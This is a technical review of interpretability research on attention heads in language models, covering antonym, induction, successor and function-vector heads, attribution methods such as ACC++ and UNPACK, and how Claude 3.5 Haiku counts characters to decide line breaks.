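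The online post *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* gives evidence about what such heads copy. Its author searched the OV circuits of models of various sizes and designs, found heads that turn "hot" into "cold" and "north" into "south", and checked their function by ablation. An OV circuit alone would reverse "hot" in any sentence, so the query makes the reversal depend on context.

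A second model gave similar but not identical results. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) retrained GPT-2 to use very few attention connections, then examined how it processed the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". Five heads, each linking "large" directly to the last position, carried 80 per cent of the effect of the "large" features on the prediction "small". Ordinary GPT-2 needed more than forty heads to carry the same share.

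Draye and colleagues report that their result agrees with the one for "petit". But in their model, the "opposite" features act mainly through the keys at "large", while the queries depend mostly on features for bracketed text. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "opposite" features that mattered were in the queries. Both models connect "opposite" with the adjective before reversing it, but seem to make the connection at different positions.

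### Selecting an answer

Another prompt for Claude 3.5 Haiku is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The heads that carry "B" to the answer respond to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. Part of this response comes from the constant term in the query, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. This tendency is stronger when features at the reading position indicate that a multiple-choice answer comes next.

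Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" feature on option B and, in further runs, also adding it to option A or option C. These edits to the keys changed the model's answer, in line with the explanation. This is a good test because the researchers changed where the feature was active without changing the question or the years. The test doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The graph suggests that "correct answer" combines a feature for 1945 as the end of the war with features from the question, but large error terms leave the details unclear.

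Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) then used *HeadVis* to study what one of these answer-selection heads does on ordinary text. The tool shows a head's attention patterns over a large collection of texts, along with its QK attributions and similar attributions for what it copies. None of the texts with the strongest attention contained a multiple-choice question. This isn't surprising, since such questions are rare and a head is unlikely to specialize in them.

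In the examples studied, the OV circuit always copied what was stored at the attended token. The QK circuit matched content the model had somehow marked as relevant with the position the head attended from, where the model was about to produce such content. This happened in sentiment classification, a dialogue between two speakers, and multiple-choice questions.

The features differed in each case. The query feature for multiple choice, for example, never occurred together with the key feature for sentiment. The head might therefore have many separate jobs that only look alike to a person. Luger and colleagues investigated this by multiplying the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and searching for other features that ended up close to it. They found other features that mark relevant content. These features are nearly perpendicular to "correct answer" in the residual stream,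 but the key matrix maps them to similar keys. The query matrix likewise maps the features at the reading position to similar queries.

This is evidence from the trained weights that the head treats the cases alike. Luger and colleagues' "best guess" is that the head does a single job, but they are not fully convinced because they looked at only a handful of examples. They also lack a description precise enough to be proved wrong. Olah's team could use "this curve faces left" to predict which photographs should not activate a curve detector, whereas almost anything a model repeats could count as "relevant".

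### Induction on a rhyme

Induction is easier to define, even when the match is loose. In one poem that Luger and colleagues examined, a head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" has not appeared before, so literal induction would have no match. The largest QK contribution pairs a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head has matched the rhyme and attended to the line break after it.

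This head differs from a literal induction head only in its looser matching. Its OV circuit works the same way, turning "this token is a line break" into "predict a line break".

Luger and colleagues found other induction heads that match translations, antonyms, the first items of two lists, or "aunt" with "uncle". In Claude 3.5 Haiku, induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers tend to make looser matches. This suggests that an induction head can apply one rule to whatever features are available at its layer, so it needs no new mechanism to match on sound or meaning, which are more abstract than tokens.

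### Competition, position and error

QK attribution explains the score at one position, but not how that score competes with others under softmax. In the made-up example, "Sally" scored 3.6 and got a weight of 0.80. If one of the nine other positions had also scored 3.6, the weight would have fallen to 0.45, even though every contribution to the score at "Sally" would have stayed the same. Kamath and colleagues can also calculate attributions, including negative ones, for the competing positions, but they have to look by hand for the competitors that matter.

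Luger and colleagues point out that a head could use this competition to prioritize A over B by giving A a higher score, so that it attends to A when A is present and to B otherwise. Their examples covered one pair of positions at a time, so they could not have revealed such a rule. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) addresses competition in the weights by applying softmax across all the features that could serve as keys. This ranks the features, but in a real text a feature competes only with those that are present.

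A second gap is the role of position. In models that rotate their queries and keys, the match between two features also depends on the distance between their tokens. If a text mentions several people with titles, "Sally" should attend to the nearest title, but the features in the "Aunt Sally" example do not explain how. Kamath and colleagues left this question for later.

A third gap is that the error terms, which are part of the exact sum, have no description. In the multiple-choice case, they blocked the last step of the explanation. Three methods from 2026 avoid this source of error by not using sparse autoencoders.

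### Contrastive covariance

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, the researcher first picks a property, such as the category of an item in a list. The next step is to collect many queries, each with one key that matches it in this property and one that does not, and to keep everything else the same. With q for the query and k for the key, the method computes

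ΔC = average of qkᵀ for matching pairs − average of qkᵀ for non-matching pairs

Anything unrelated to the property cancels out. Singular value decomposition, which Franco and Crovella used on whole QK matrices, then splits ΔC into pairs of directions that carry the property. Each pair has one direction in the queries and one in the keys.

The researchers first trained single attention heads on artificial data with two known properties. The method recovered the right number of dimensions for each property as long as the head had room for both. With less room, the head stored the properties in overlapping directions and the method gave wrong counts. When the researchers swapped both properties between two positions, all the attention moved from one position to the other.

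Some heads in Llama 3.1-8B attend to list items from a requested category, such as fruits. Each of the five categories studied needed only one direction. Swapping the components along these five directions between a fruit and an animal moved far more attention to the animal than swapping along five random directions. The swap moved much of the attention but not all of it, so the heads must also use features outside these directions.

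In another test, the prompt listed nine objects in nine boxes, and the model had to say where one of them was. The heads used the objects' order, which took two or three dimensions, and their identity, which took nine or ten. Swapping only the order or only the identity moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it. The method can also divide each score into a part due to order, a part due to identity and an unexplained remainder. Its main limitation is that someone has to think of the property beforehand, so it would not have found an equivalent of the high-low frequency detectors, which nobody expected.

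### ACC++

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, explain where a head attends without choosing properties in advance. Their method, ACC++, builds on Franco and Crovella's signal tracing. It splits the head's input into candidate signals. Each signal is what one earlier component wrote along one singular direction of the head's QK matrix. ACC++ then removes the most important signals one by one until the attention weight on the chosen position falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the circuit, and the search continues from the attention heads that wrote them.

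An earlier version of the method, ACC, used a linear approximation of attention. ACC++ works with the actual softmax, so a signal counts only if it helps one position against its competitors. The softmax also affects how to measure a signal's importance. Suppose a head scores two positions 5 and 0, giving the first a weight of 0.993. The weight hardly responds to a tiny change in the score, so extrapolating from its gradient predicts that removing the whole score would lower the weight by 0.03. It would actually fall by 0.49. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) warns that gradients underestimate the effects of ablation in this situation. ACC++ instead adds up the gradient along a path from having no signals to having them all present. It also applies the rotations for position to each token's vectors, so a single QK matrix per head gives the correct score at any distance.

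ACC++ typically produces circuits two to ten times smaller than those from ACC. For the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, the average circuit shrank from 639 edges to 154. Attention drops when ACC++ removes the signals it identifies, but this is weak evidence for those signals because the method keeps removing signals until attention drops. Ablating some of them also often reduced the model's performance on the name task while barely changing the residual stream, which is better evidence.

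Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal and then judge whether the description fitted texts with a strong signal better than random texts. The description fitted better for 63 per cent of signals in GPT-2 small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in the larger Gemma-2 2B. Passing this test means only that a description is better than chance.

Some descriptions are informative. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a parallel pair, and this mark causes name mover 9.9 to attend to "Kelly". When the correct name comes first in the sentence, the same head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. This fits Kissane and colleagues' earlier finding that the circuit tracks which side of "and" a name is on. But ACC++ does not trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, so its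 explanations often stop at an MLP.

### UNPACK

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) describes a method called UNPACK, which passes credit backwards from the prediction through the whole model, including the MLPs. When credit reaches a head, UNPACK first divides it among the positions the head read from. It then splits each share into three equal parts, one each for the components that contributed to the query, the key and the value.

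UNPACK also measures how strongly one component influences where a later head attends, using the standard deviation of the component's contributions to the attention scores across positions. A component that adds 2 to every position's attention score has a measured influence of zero, which is right because softmax would produce the same attention pattern without it.

To validate these scores, Chen and colleagues removed a component's output from the input to all later attention layers or all later MLPs, then measured how much the model's prediction error on ordinary text increased. They did this for 56 to 156 combinations of component and layer type in each of five Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Among components from the same layer, the rank correlation between the score and the increase in prediction error was between 0.72 and 0.96, where 1 means identical rankings.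 Unlike the test built into ACC++, these ablations were not used to produce the scores.

The second check used three connections that Wang and colleagues had traced in the name-completion circuit, including the one from S-inhibition heads to the queries of name movers. UNPACK found the expected heads in at least 95 per cent of cases, with a median rank of 3 or better. It also distinguished inputs to queries from inputs to keys, ranking S-inhibition heads first among the contributors to the name movers' queries but only tenth for their keys.

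UNPACK shows which component influenced a head and through which input, but not what feature the component wrote. It also holds the attention weights fixed while assigning credit, so it measures a component's contribution to a prediction, which can differ from the effect of removing that component. In GPT-2 small, first-layer components got high credit on every prompt. Chen and colleagues compared the name sentences with sentences that had three different names, and therefore no repetition to detect. In the three-name sentences, components of the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 were among the contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while those in the first layer hardly changed. The comparison separates components that serve the task from those that are always active, but it needs a matching sentence in which the task is absent. Chen and colleagues had no such sentence for a second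 task, in which the model has to predict a larger number.

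## Heads that apply a relation or carry a task

An attention head can use a relation in either of its two circuits. The QK circuit can make the head attend to items related to the one at the reading position. The OV circuit can turn the item the head reads into a related one, as in heads that turn "petit" into "grand". A head's output may also specify which relation later layers should apply. Researchers have found examples of all three, but most are single heads or sets of heads, and the rest of the computation is unknown.

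### Attending to the item that does not belong

Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to find a head in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends mostly between places, along with some people and sports teams. The head gives little attention to items that belong with the one it is attending from, which the researchers call same-set suppression. For example, it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. In a test sentence, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi instead of Modrić, although only Modrić had played for Real Madrid.

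To test the idea, they generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and stated that all of them were in one country, although one was foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the other four.

The head's query and key matrices explain this. Luger and colleagues computed a query for each country and a key for each city, subtracted the averages, and compared their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposites. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have an average similarity of +0.17. After the head's matrices are applied, the average is −0.47, compared with +0.01 for cities in other countries. The model already represents a country and its cities as somewhat alike, and the head uses that similarity to lower the attention scores between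 them.

The head therefore needs no feature for "foreign". Suppose four of the country's own cities each score −2 and the foreign city scores 0. If we ignore other words, softmax gives the foreign city a weight of 0.65 and each of the others 0.09. An induction head's matching table has large positive values on its diagonal, whereas this head's table of countries and cities would have negative values where a country is paired with its own cities. The same simple description would cover every country in the table.

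This account fits ordinary text less well. Some of the texts in which the head is most active are not about places, and others mention several places in one region with no odd one out. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. In the QK attribution, the largest contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature paired with a Zambian feature at "a". An earlier head had written the Zambian feature there after attending to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity.

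When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, and with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it fell to 0.10. With the 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27. This is higher, as the explanation predicts, but still far below 0.87, so a mismatch between countries explains only part of the original weight.

Luger and colleagues say they only partly understand this head. They showed how it compares countries with cities and, in one text, which earlier head supplied the feature it used. Their tests changed words in the prompt, which gives weaker evidence than editing features inside the model. They did not report what the head copies, how later layers use it, or whether other models have a similar head, so the head is one component of a circuit that nobody has traced.

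### From Monday to Tuesday

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, described heads whose OV circuits turn an item into the next one in its sequence, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "first" into "second". They found them by multiplying weight matrices:

S = W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E)

This is the copying table used for induction heads, except that each token first passes through the model's first MLP layer. In the column for "Monday", a successor head should have a larger value for "Tuesday" than for any other day. Gould and colleagues ran this check on eight sequences, including numbers, months and letters, and required a head to pass for more than half the items. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models, with sizes from 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

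They also asked whether the head has one rule for all sequences or a memorised list for each. In Pythia-1.4B, the vector for a token such as "February" splits roughly into two parts, one for "second in its sequence" and one for "month". The researchers learned this split from ordinary sequences, then took the position part from Roman numerals, which they had not used for training. Combining the position part of "III" with the sequence part of "Monday" gave "Wednesday", and combining it with that of "January" gave "March". The method failed only for I, V and X, which are also letters. However, the successor head did not always produce the right next item when given a recombined vector.

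A sparse autoencoder revealed features shared by numbers with the same last digit, such as "2", "32" and "172". "February" and "second" also share the feature for two. Subtracting the feature for five from the vector for "fifth" and adding the feature for seven makes the head favour "eighth". Such edits worked in 89 per cent of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53 per cent for months, provided that the new digit was larger than the old one. They worked much less well for smaller digits, because the head has a general bias towards later items, and they failed for days and letters. The head's abstract representation of "next" is therefore shared across some sequences but not all.

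The same head also does other things on ordinary text. Gould and colleagues measured where it improved the model's predictions in 128 randomly chosen passages. Incrementing accounted for 38 per cent of the improvement, the largest share, but the head also helped to complete acronyms, such as "MR" after "Medical Research Council Technology (".

*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) identifies head 9.1 in GPT-2 small as a successor head. The head has a successor score of 87 per cent on the numerals from 1 to 97, while the average head scores 3 per cent.

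Finding a successor head does not show how much a model relies on it. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, asked three models, each with about a billion active parameters, to continue sequences of five items. Xu ablated the five heads in each model that seemed to attend most selectively to the current item, as successor heads should. Accuracy fell by 38 percentage points in Pythia 1B and 81 in OLMo 1B, but by only 2 in OLMoE. Ablating OLMoE's previous-token heads lowered its accuracy by 58 points. Even the large drop in OLMo 1B is hard to interpret, because all five heads were in the first layer, where ablating five random heads lowered accuracy by 57 points on average.

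Xu chose the heads by where they attend, without checking their OV circuits, and so may well have missed successor heads in OLMoE. The result still shows that continuing a sequence can depend heavily on heads that do not increment anything.

Successor heads, which map an item in a sequence to the next one, have unusually readable weights and recur in more models than most heads. Gould and colleagues use the term "circuit" for the path that runs from the token, through the first MLP layer and the head, to the prediction. The term is fair for the step from "Monday" to "Tuesday", but the path does not explain how the model detects that it should continue a sequence.

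### Applying a rule to new symbols

In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) traced a longer computation in a small transformer that learns rules from its prompt. The model has an encoder, which reads the prompt, and a decoder, which writes the answer while attending to the encoder's output. Each has two layers with eight heads. In a typical prompt, the question is "A S B". The prompt defines A as red, B as blue and D as pink, and includes one worked example, in which "B S D" gives "pink blue pink".

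The example shows that S outputs the colour of the symbol on its right, then the colour of the one on its left, then the colour of the one on its right again, so the answer to "A S B" is "blue red blue". The colours and rules change from prompt to prompt, and the model answered 94 per cent of 2,000 new prompts correctly.

The heads find the first colour of the answer like this:

| Head | Attends from | Attends to | What it passes on |
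|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive-retrieval and function-retrieval | first "pink" in the example | "D" and "S" in the example | this colour belongs to the third symbol |
| Question-broadcast | "B" in its definition | "B" in the question | B is the third symbol in the question |
| Primitive-pairing | "blue" | "B" in its definition | blue belongs to the third symbol in the question |
| Scanner | start of the answer | first "pink" in the example | the next colour belongs to the third symbol |
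| Output | start of the answer | "blue" | "blue" as the next word |

S counts as the second symbol. The output head matches "third" in its query with "third" in the key at "blue". This works whatever the colours are, so the same heads can apply a rule to symbols they have never seen together. The circuit is a clear case of relational abstraction because it keeps an item's role separate from the item itself.

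Tang and colleagues tested the explanation by swapping the position information for A and B before the question-broadcast head passed it on. The output head's attention moved from "red" to "blue", as the explanation predicted, and accuracy fell from 94 to 76 per cent. Shuffling positions at random did not cause the same shift. The answer changed less than the attention did because two other heads also help produce it. Every step has some backup, since removing any single head did little damage.

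This circuit runs from the prompt to the answer, and each head's output has a clear use downstream. A second model with more layers, fewer heads per layer and longer answers formed the same kinds of head. There is less evidence from the weights. The researchers confirmed that the output head's OV circuit copies colours, but they identified most of the other heads by attention patterns and ablation, and they did not analyse the MLP layers. The abstraction is also narrow, since writing "S A B" instead of "A S B" reduced the model's accuracy to chance.

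Whether large language models contain this circuit is an open question. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes a related mechanism, "symbolic induction heads" in the middle layers that continue a pattern of abstract symbols instead of tokens. It also reports that the output of these heads can act as a function vector, a single vector that represents a task. Tang and colleagues looked for such vectors in their small model but could not decode which function a prompt used. Their model seems to look up the rule in the example one colour at a time, without forming a summary of it.

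### A task in a single vector

Given a few pairs such as "hot: cold" and "big: small", a language model can complete "clean:" with "dirty". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small set of heads carries the information about which task the pairs demonstrate. They extracted it in four steps:

1. Run the model on many prompts for one task and record each head's average output at the last token.
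2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that the pairs no longer demonstrate anything. Run the model again, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Repeat this for every head and many tasks, and keep the heads with the largest average effect. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they kept 10 of 448.
4. Add up those heads' average outputs for one task t. The sum is the function vector, v_t = Σ_h ā_h(t), where ā_h(t) is the average output of head h.

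They then added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers, using a prompt that contained only a new word and no examples. Across six tasks, this raised accuracy from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent in GPT-J and from 8 to 84 per cent in Llama 2 70B, counting only questions that the model could answer when it had ten examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. After a phrase like "The word 'x' means", it raised the share of completions that contained the opposite from 1.5 to 55 per cent.

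The vector is more than a list of likely answers. Todd and colleagues converted the vector for opposites directly into predictions and got words such as "lesser" and "negate". A new vector built to match the original's top 100 words gave 4.8 per cent accuracy on opposites, compared with 48.2 per cent for the original. Adding vectors in late layers had little effect, which suggests that the layers between that point and the output have to carry out the task.

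Some vectors can also be combined. To get a vector for "give the capital of the last country in the list", the researchers computed

copy the last item + capital of the first item − copy the first item

This gave 60 per cent accuracy, better than the 32 per cent that GPT-J achieved with ten examples. The same method gave only 6 per cent for translating the last word into French.

The heads behind these vectors mostly attend to the answers in the examples, much as induction heads would. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2 per cent of heads of each kind did not overlap in seven of the models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the other five. Ablating function-vector heads seriously damaged performance on tasks taught by example. In models with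 more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads did about as little damage as ablating random heads, as long as the top function-vector heads were left intact.

This partly conflicts with Olsson and colleagues' claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning, but the two teams measured different things. On Olsson and colleagues' 2022 measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. Yin and Steinhardt also saw many induction heads turn into function-vector heads during training, but saw none change the other way.

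### How abstract a function vector is

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested seven relations in four models with up to 72 billion parameters. They found that function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when they came from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. This suggests that function vectors don't represent a relation such as "opposite" in the abstract, because an abstract representation should be much the same whether the examples are in English, in French or in multiple-choice form.

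The vectors also carried the format of their prompts. In one test on Llama 3.1 70B, the prompt mixed pairs of opposites with translations into French and ended with "salty". A vector for opposites taken from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. A vector from French examples instead raised the probability of the beginnings of French words, and one from multiple-choice examples raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.

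The researchers then searched for heads that produce similar outputs for prompts that share a relation, even when the prompts differ in format. They added up these heads' outputs to form "concept vectors". In the "salty" test, concept vectors from English, French and multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points, respectively. In every model, the top five heads for concept vectors were all different from the top five for function vectors. Concept vectors had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation.

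So the heads that represent a relation most abstractly differ from those that make the model apply it. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that one set may detect the relation while the other applies it, or that the more abstract set may be a backup, but they did not test either idea. Their search favoured heads that distinguish all seven relations, so it may have missed a head that represents only opposites.

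*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) also points to this dependence on the prompt. It reports that function vectors tend to work only when they are taken from the colon tokens just before an answer.

Interventions provide strong evidence for function-vector heads, which recur in many models. The main gaps in the circuit are the steps before and after these heads. The procedure does not explain how the heads derive the task from the examples, or which later components combine "opposite" and "clean" to produce "dirty". It also does not analyze the weights, since the vector is an average of activations.

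### Heads that repeat the context

Context can also make a model more likely to give a wrong answer. The prompt "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is" raises the probability of "Tokyo", although the correct answer is Beijing. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) names this effect contextual entrainment. Any token that has appeared in the prompt, even a random one, becomes more likely, though meaning affects by how much. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that entrainment affects the opinions a model expresses as well as its factual answers.

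*Llama See, Llama Do* also identified heads whose removal reduces the effect. Its searches found different heads for different relations, such as the one between countries and their capitals, which suggested that each relation had largely its own mechanism. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested this on 19 relations in Llama 3.1-8B. For each relation, they trained one on-off switch per head to find the 80 heads whose removal best restored the model's preference for the correct answer. They also ran one search on a mixture of all 19 relations.

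Their measure is based on the margin M, the score of the correct answer minus the score of the distracting one:

recovery = (M without the heads − M distracted) / (M undistracted − M distracted)

If the distraction lowers the margin from 5 to 1 and removing the heads raises it to 4, the recovery is 0.75.

The 80 heads from the mixed search had an average recovery of 1.46, slightly better than the 1.40 for heads chosen separately for each relation. Of those 80 heads, 75 also appeared in at least one separate search. On average, a separate search shared 33 heads with the mixed one, versus about 6 expected by chance. Heads that the separate searches seldom found had a recovery of only 0.08. The pattern was similar in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, where 79 of the 80 shared heads reappeared in the separate searches.

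The earlier finding was therefore incomplete rather than wrong. Each search returns both shared and more specific heads, and the specific ones do matter. Heads chosen for one relation worked best on that relation, somewhat less well on similar ones, and worst on unrelated ones. Two kinds of part-whole relation, for example, count as similar.

A recovery above 1 calls for caution because it means that removing the heads did more than undo the distraction. Zheng and Shi also tried a gentler intervention, replacing the shared heads' outputs at the last position with outputs from the undistracted prompt. This recovered 60 per cent of the lost margin. Removing the shared heads completely did not harm the model's recall of facts in prompts without a distraction, whereas removing the heads for a single relation often did. Removing the shared heads did slightly impair the model's ability to learn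 made-up pairings from a prompt, so these heads probably have some legitimate use.

Zheng and Shi isolated a set of heads with a common effect, but they did not show that these heads form a circuit. They did not trace the connections between the heads or examine their weights, and they note that ablation does not reveal how the model chooses between the two answers. Some of the shared heads may be ordinary induction heads. In the prompt about capitals, "Tokyo" followed the first "is", so the induction rule alone would predict "Tokyo" after the second "is".

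## Heads that measure or summarise long stretches of text

Most of the heads described so far attend to one token or a few. Global abstraction requires heads that combine information from many tokens, because no single position stores facts such as the length of the current line or whether a passage uses British or American spelling.

### Deciding when to break a line

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a fixed maximum line width. To continue such a text, a language model has to predict a newline whenever the next word will not fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In the paper's main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has reached character 42. The next word, "aluminum.", needs ten characters with its space, but only eight are left, so the model predicts a newline.

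None of these numbers is in the input, because tokens are not labelled with their lengths. The model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the line width from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of the next word.

The researchers first looked for the mechanism with activation patching and probes, which are simple models trained to predict a quantity from activations. They made little progress because they did not know which quantities to look for. They then found candidate quantities using an attribution graph and QK attributions. At the reading position, the top feature was "the current count is 35–50", and at the last newline it was "the previous line was 40–60 characters long".

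### A curve for the character count

Gurnee and colleagues used a variant of the sparse autoencoder to find ten features that represent the current count. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and two are usually active at once. The ranges widen as the count rises.

The researchers also averaged the residual stream after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. Six directions captured 95 per cent of the variation among these averages, which lie along a twisting curve. The ten features mark points on the curve, and mixtures of neighbouring features approximate the points between them.

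If the count is stored along a curve that bends through several dimensions, the vectors for different counts can have similar lengths and still be easy to tell apart. On a straight line, the model would need very long vectors for the high counts to keep 150 positions far enough apart.

### Building the count

Five heads in the first layer produce most of the count. Each attends to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output depends on how much attention it still gives the newline.

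A hypothetical head attends only to the newline for four tokens, then spreads its attention over up to eight more. Tokens average about four characters, so while the head attends to the newline, it writes an estimate of about 4 × 4 = 16 characters. Once the newline is out of range, at least 12 tokens have passed, so it writes about 12 × 4 = 48. It also adjusts the estimate if the tokens it reads are longer or shorter than average.

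One such head gives a crude estimate, and its outputs lie almost along a straight line. The five first-layer heads switch at different distances, so the sum of their outputs traces a curve. Heads in the second layer repeat the procedure and use the first layer's estimate to refine the count. The five first-layer heads explain 93 per cent of the variation in the true count, and 11 heads across both layers explain 97 per cent. Probes trained to read the count after the second layer are still typically off by about five characters.

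The model seems to measure the line width in a similar way, with a partly different set of heads. Luger and colleagues later found that one of these heads also does two unrelated jobs. Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. It might take the largest or average the most recent.

### Comparing the count with the width

Later heads, called boundary heads, attend from the current token to the last newline when the line is nearly full. They need a score that is high when the width k is slightly larger than the count i. If the model stored both as plain numbers, the attention score would be proportional to their product, which doesn't measure the difference. If it stored them as angles on a circle, the head's QK matrix could rotate one by a fixed offset ε, giving

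score = cos(ω(i + ε − k))

where ω is the angle per character. With ω at 2 degrees and ε at 8 characters, the two schemes compare as follows:

| Count | Line width | Characters left | Score from plain numbers | Score from angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 40 | 500 | 0.44 |
| 42 | 50 | 8 | 2,100 | 1.00 |
| 42 | 100 | 58 | 4,200 | −0.17 |
| 92 | 100 | 8 | 9,200 | 1.00 |

With these angles, the score is highest whenever eight characters are left, whatever the line width. The boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku do much the same with the twisting curve. When Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the probe directions for character count and line width by one head's query and key matrices, each count lined up with a slightly larger width.

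One boundary head is not enough to distinguish how many characters are left, because the output of the first one examined is nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Two more heads in the same layer have different offsets, and the sum of their three outputs separates every value in the relevant range.

In its late layers, the model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it does not. On real data, a boundary fitted to average activations ranked a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen non-break 91 per cent of the time. Some errors arise because the model cannot always predict the next word.

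### Editing the count and distracting the heads

To test whether the model uses the curve, the researchers deleted the count directions from an early layer. This did much more damage than deleting random directions, but only where the next token was a newline. They then changed the apparent count in the "aluminum" example from 42 to other values c:

a′ = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

Here a is the activation and μ_c is the average activation at count c. Editing only the six main directions, in three early layers and at the last two tokens, changed whether the model broke the line. A similar edit to the model's representation of the number of characters left also changed this.

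These edits confirm what the representations do. The evidence about the heads comes mostly from their weights and attention patterns, along with one test that used an altered prompt. On ordinary text, some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to "@@", a marker in listings of changes to code, where counting may need to start from the marker. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example, the heads attended to it and the newline prediction was disrupted. Most of 180 other character pairs left the newline as the top prediction. The exceptions were mainly symbols from code, such as ">>" and "}}". Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more.

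This largely qualifies as a circuit, because the researchers traced the count from the token lengths to the newline and read several of the steps from the weights. The final decision is less well understood, especially when the next word consists of several tokens.

### Count features and curve detectors

Gurnee and colleagues compare the count features to curve detectors, and the two are closely alike in some respects. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) measured a bell-shaped response around each neuron's preferred orientation. Count features have similar overlapping responses that together cover the length of a line.

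The two families also share a side effect of fitting many directions into a small space. Neighbouring count features point in similar directions, more distant ones in partly opposite directions, and still more distant ones in slightly similar directions again. Gurnee and colleagues showed that compressing a highly curved loop into a few dimensions should produce this rippling. Olah had predicted similar ripples for curve detectors, and Gorton observed them in InceptionV1.

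A boundary head's score stays roughly the same when the count and the width both grow by the same number of characters, which loosely resembles the rotational symmetry of the curve circuit. The match is not exact because orientations form a closed circle, while a line of text has a beginning and an end. The count features also cover wider ranges as the count grows, so a shift of ten characters matters less at 120 than at 20.

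The count features also differ from the original curve detectors in that each is a direction from a learned list rather than a single neuron. Goodfire's caution about such directions applies here too. However, lists of different sizes gave features with very similar ranges, which suggests that the features are not arbitrary. Some features did split. Of three that are active between about 20 and 45 characters, one responds at every line width, one responds more strongly on wide lines, and one responds more strongly near the line's end.

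The greatest difference is in construction. The counting heads depend on attention patterns that change with every line. Gurnee and colleagues offered only a toy model of counting with a single head, far less than the handmade network in *Curve Circuits*.

Some evidence suggests that the count curve recurs in other models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) describes tests of GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on text wrapped at 150 characters. Gemma-2-9B predicted 78 per cent of the newlines correctly and Pythia-410M predicted 64 per cent. GPT-2 XL predicted only 20 per cent despite being much larger than Pythia-410M, so training data probably matters more than size. The stronger models had smooth count curves, and Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B had features that peaked at particular counts. Probes recovered the count best in layers 3 to 18, depending on the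 model, and never in the first two layers, where one might expect it based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. T-Tech did not trace any heads, so these models may build the same representation with a different circuit.

### Averaging over the context

Some heads attend broadly and depend little on which tokens they read. In GPT-2, which adds a vector for each position to the token vectors, the key at position i splits roughly into a content part Eᵢ and a position part Pᵢ. For a query q, the attention weight is then

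aᵢ = pᵢcᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼcⱼ

where cᵢ = exp(q · Eᵢ) and pᵢ is proportional to exp(q · Pᵢ), leaving out the usual scaling. The values of p, adjusted to sum to one, are the head's positional kernel. In the first layer, this is the attention pattern the head would have if every token were the same. Kernels in GPT-2 small have three common shapes. Some are concentrated on the last few tokens, some fade slowly with distance, and some are nearly flat.

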